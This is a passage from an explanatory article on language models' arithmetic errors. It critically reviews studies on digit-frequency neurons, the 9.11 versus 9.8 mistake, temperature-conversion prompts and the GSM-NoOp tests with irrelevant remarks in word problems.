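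### What pruning corrected and damaged

Shao and colleagues pruned the 0.01% of neurons most selective for the digit 1, removing their output whenever the model was about to write a digit. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, this would be about 46 neurons, compared with the 500 neurons linked to Bible verses that Transluce switched off.

In some of the errors that pruning corrected, the model had added an extra 1 or written a 1 in place of the right digit. One model reduced an equation to 366k = 5856 and then wrote k = 161. After pruning, it wrote 16, which is correct. Another miscopied 14100 from the question as 14110, and a third changed −5240 to −5241 between two lines of its working.

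The overall results are much less impressive. The table averages the four kinds of multistep problem. "Corrected" is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right. The paper gives the change in accuracy in two places, with different figures for the same 0.01% of neurons.

| Model | Ones before | Ones after | Corrected | Change in accuracy, main text | Change in accuracy, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
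| Llama 2 7B | 14.0% | 10.2% | 0.6% | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 11.0% | 1.0% | −0.3 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7% | 13.7% | 4.6% | +0.6 points | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.4% | 12.5% | 1.7% | +0.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Average | 14.7% | 11.8% | 2.0% | +0.2 points | 0.0 points |

Pruning corrected about 20 answers out of 1,000. Since the change in accuracy is the share of answers corrected minus the share spoiled, pruning also spoiled 18 to 20. In both sets of figures, Mistral lost 1.4 points on number sequences.

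Shao and colleagues argue that the corrections are unlikely to be coincidences, because most of the corrected answers originally contained a wrong small digit. But an intervention that suppresses the digit 1 will mostly correct errors that contain a wrong 1. It should also spoil answers in which a 1 is correct, and the researchers don't describe examining the spoiled answers in the same way.

Two comparisons in the results suggest that many of the corrections came from disturbing the model in general. Pruning half as many neurons reduced the share of ones less, to 12.8%, but corrected as many answers (2.0%). In Mistral, pruning removed most of the excess ones but did not improve accuracy. If the excess had caused a large share of Mistral's errors, accuracy should have risen.

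The researchers don't report a control that prunes 46 random neurons in the same layers, so it is unclear how many answers would change after losing any 46. They also forced the model to write a digit at every step where they pruned, so a fair control would apply this restriction without the pruning. Transluce's experiment did include random neurons for comparison, and the experiment's gain of 21 percentage points was over 100 times the average gain in this study.

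Pruning shows that these neurons help produce the digit 1, so they are an internal cause of its overproduction. The evidence that this overproduction causes wrong answers is much weaker, consisting of a handful of convincing examples. Shao and colleagues accept that they have found only a correlation between the preference for 1 and the training text. Showing that the text causes the preference would require training models on text with different digit frequencies.

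### Could a preference for 1 affect 9.11?

In all 1,280 of Transluce's questions, including those about 9.8 and 9.11, the first digit after the decimal point is 1 in the wrong answer and between 6 and 9 in the right one. A general preference for the digit 1 would therefore favour the wrong answer every time. Some of the gain from switching off the verse neurons could have come from weakening such a preference, but nobody appears to have tested this.

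But a preference for small digits would also favour 9.3 over 9.8, and Llama always got such pairs right, so the preference could matter only when the numerical signal is already weak. Llama 3.1 also writes "11" as a single token, while Shao and colleagues studied neurons in models that write one digit at a time.

The pair 9.8 and 9.75 would also help here. Under Benford's law, 7 and 8 are almost equally common, so a preference for frequent digits would hardly affect the choice, but a model that read the digits after the point as whole numbers would still choose 9.75. If Llama fails on 9.75 about as often as on 9.11, common digits are probably not the cause.

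### A formula with a familiar name

Learned associations can also help a calculation. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the function

f(x) = (9/5)x + 32,

which converts degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. In one version of the prompt, the researchers simply told the model to apply the function. In another, they began with a sentence saying that the task was to convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 did significantly better with this sentence, although it added nothing that the calculation required.

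The researchers had predicted this result. GPT-4's training text would have contained this function mostly in temperature conversions, so mentioning temperature might activate the parts of the model that had learned from them. By the same reasoning, the model should do worse on an equally simple function with no everyday use, such as (8/5)x + 27, because there is no familiar context to mention.

Many web pages state that 20 °C is 68 °F, so a model could recall that answer without calculating it, but the researchers were more interested in whether it could compute the function. An input such as 437, which gives 818.6, is a better test because few pages will contain that conversion. Another useful control would be a sentence of the same length about an unrelated conversion, such as miles to kilometres. If that sentence also helped, the benefit would come from describing the task as a conversion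 rather than from the link with temperature.

This result is only behavioural, because the experiment compared GPT-4's answers to different prompts and outside researchers can't examine the model's neurons. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of whether current models still need the hint.

Other kinds of familiarity also seem to affect accuracy. Razeghi and colleagues (2022), cited by Shao and colleagues, found that models do better on numerical tasks when the terms appear more often in the training text. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2 did well on typical tasks with short numbers, such as adding whole numbers, but averaged below 20% on fractions and scientific notation, even when the numbers had no more than four digits. But adding two fractions takes more steps than adding two whole numbers, so the rarity of fractions can explain only part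 of that gap.

### Irrelevant remarks in word problems

An irrelevant number can also come from the question itself. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems. They produced 50 versions of each problem, with different names and numbers. For a further test, GSM-NoOp, they added a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

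In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

The stronger o1-preview made a similar mistake with prices. The question gave the current prices of some school supplies, which add up to $291, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90.

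Accuracy fell in every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested. The table gives average scores for some of them with and without the added remarks.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
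| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 65%, appears to come from comparing Phi-3-mini's score on GSM-NoOp with its 83.7% on the original GSM8K. The Llama 3 8B entries also look doubtful. The versions with and without instruction tuning have identical scores on GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp, although they score 76.0% and 55.8% on GSM8K. One version's results may have been copied to the other by mistake, but this wouldn't affect the large drops in the OpenAI models' scores.

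### Why the models use the extra number

The irrelevant "five" in the kiwi problem comes from the prompt, whereas the digit frequencies and the link between 9.11 and scripture come from training. But training probably also affects what the model does with the five. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many similar problems in which such a remark called for subtraction. They also found that models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

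Worked examples did little to prevent these errors. The researchers gave models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant remark, so the prompt showed every step of the correct calculation. Scores on GSM-NoOp stayed about the same for the models with the largest drops, although some weaker models did much better. Eight correctly solved examples of other problems with irrelevant remarks didn't help Llama 3 8B either, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

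All of this evidence is behavioural. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally, but they examined only the answers, which could have several internal causes. A model might represent the five as a quantity to subtract as soon as it processes the remark. It might instead represent size as irrelevant but subtract the five anyway, because solutions to word problems usually use every number.

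Activation patching could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could write a second version of the problem in which Oliver throws away five of the kiwis, so that subtracting is correct, and copy into it the activations from the end of the original remark. If the model stopped subtracting, it would have represented the difference between a small kiwi and a discarded one, and the error would arise later. If it kept subtracting, the result would be harder to interpret, because the copied activations might not carry the relevant information.

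### Objections and newer models

The main published objection to the paper is that Mirzadeh and colleagues used the wrong statistical test to compare scores on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) make this argument in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*. With the test they recommend, the differences are not significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions.

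The objection doesn't extend to the irrelevant remarks, where the drops are much larger. The 50 versions of a template are not independent, so a cautious calculation treats each score as the result of only 100 questions. For GPT-4o, the standard error of the difference is then

√(0.949 × 0.051/100 + 0.631 × 0.369/100) ≈ 0.053,

and the drop of 0.318 is six times as large. For o1-preview the drop is about three times its standard error.

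Unclear wording is a better objection, at least for some questions. One question is how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, the difference in what the buyer pays. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. That is a mistake on a strict reading, but a reader could reasonably assume that the donation matters because the question mentions it. The kiwi problem isn't ambiguous in this way. Giving the same questions to schoolchildren would show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

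Ni tested newer models on GSM-Symbolic, but not on the questions with irrelevant remarks. GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on the main questions and 94.3% on a harder set, where each question has an extra clause that affects the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% and 85.5%, and Gemini 3, with minimal thinking, scored 26.4% and 10.5%.

Some of these scores are hard to believe. GPT-4o had scored 94.9% on the main questions in 2024, and Claude should not do ten points better on the harder set. The prompts or the automatic marking may have lowered some of the scores. GPT-5.4's results suggest that it can handle longer problems of this type. But every clause in those problems matters, so the results don't show whether it would ignore an irrelevant detail and still count the five small kiwis in the total.
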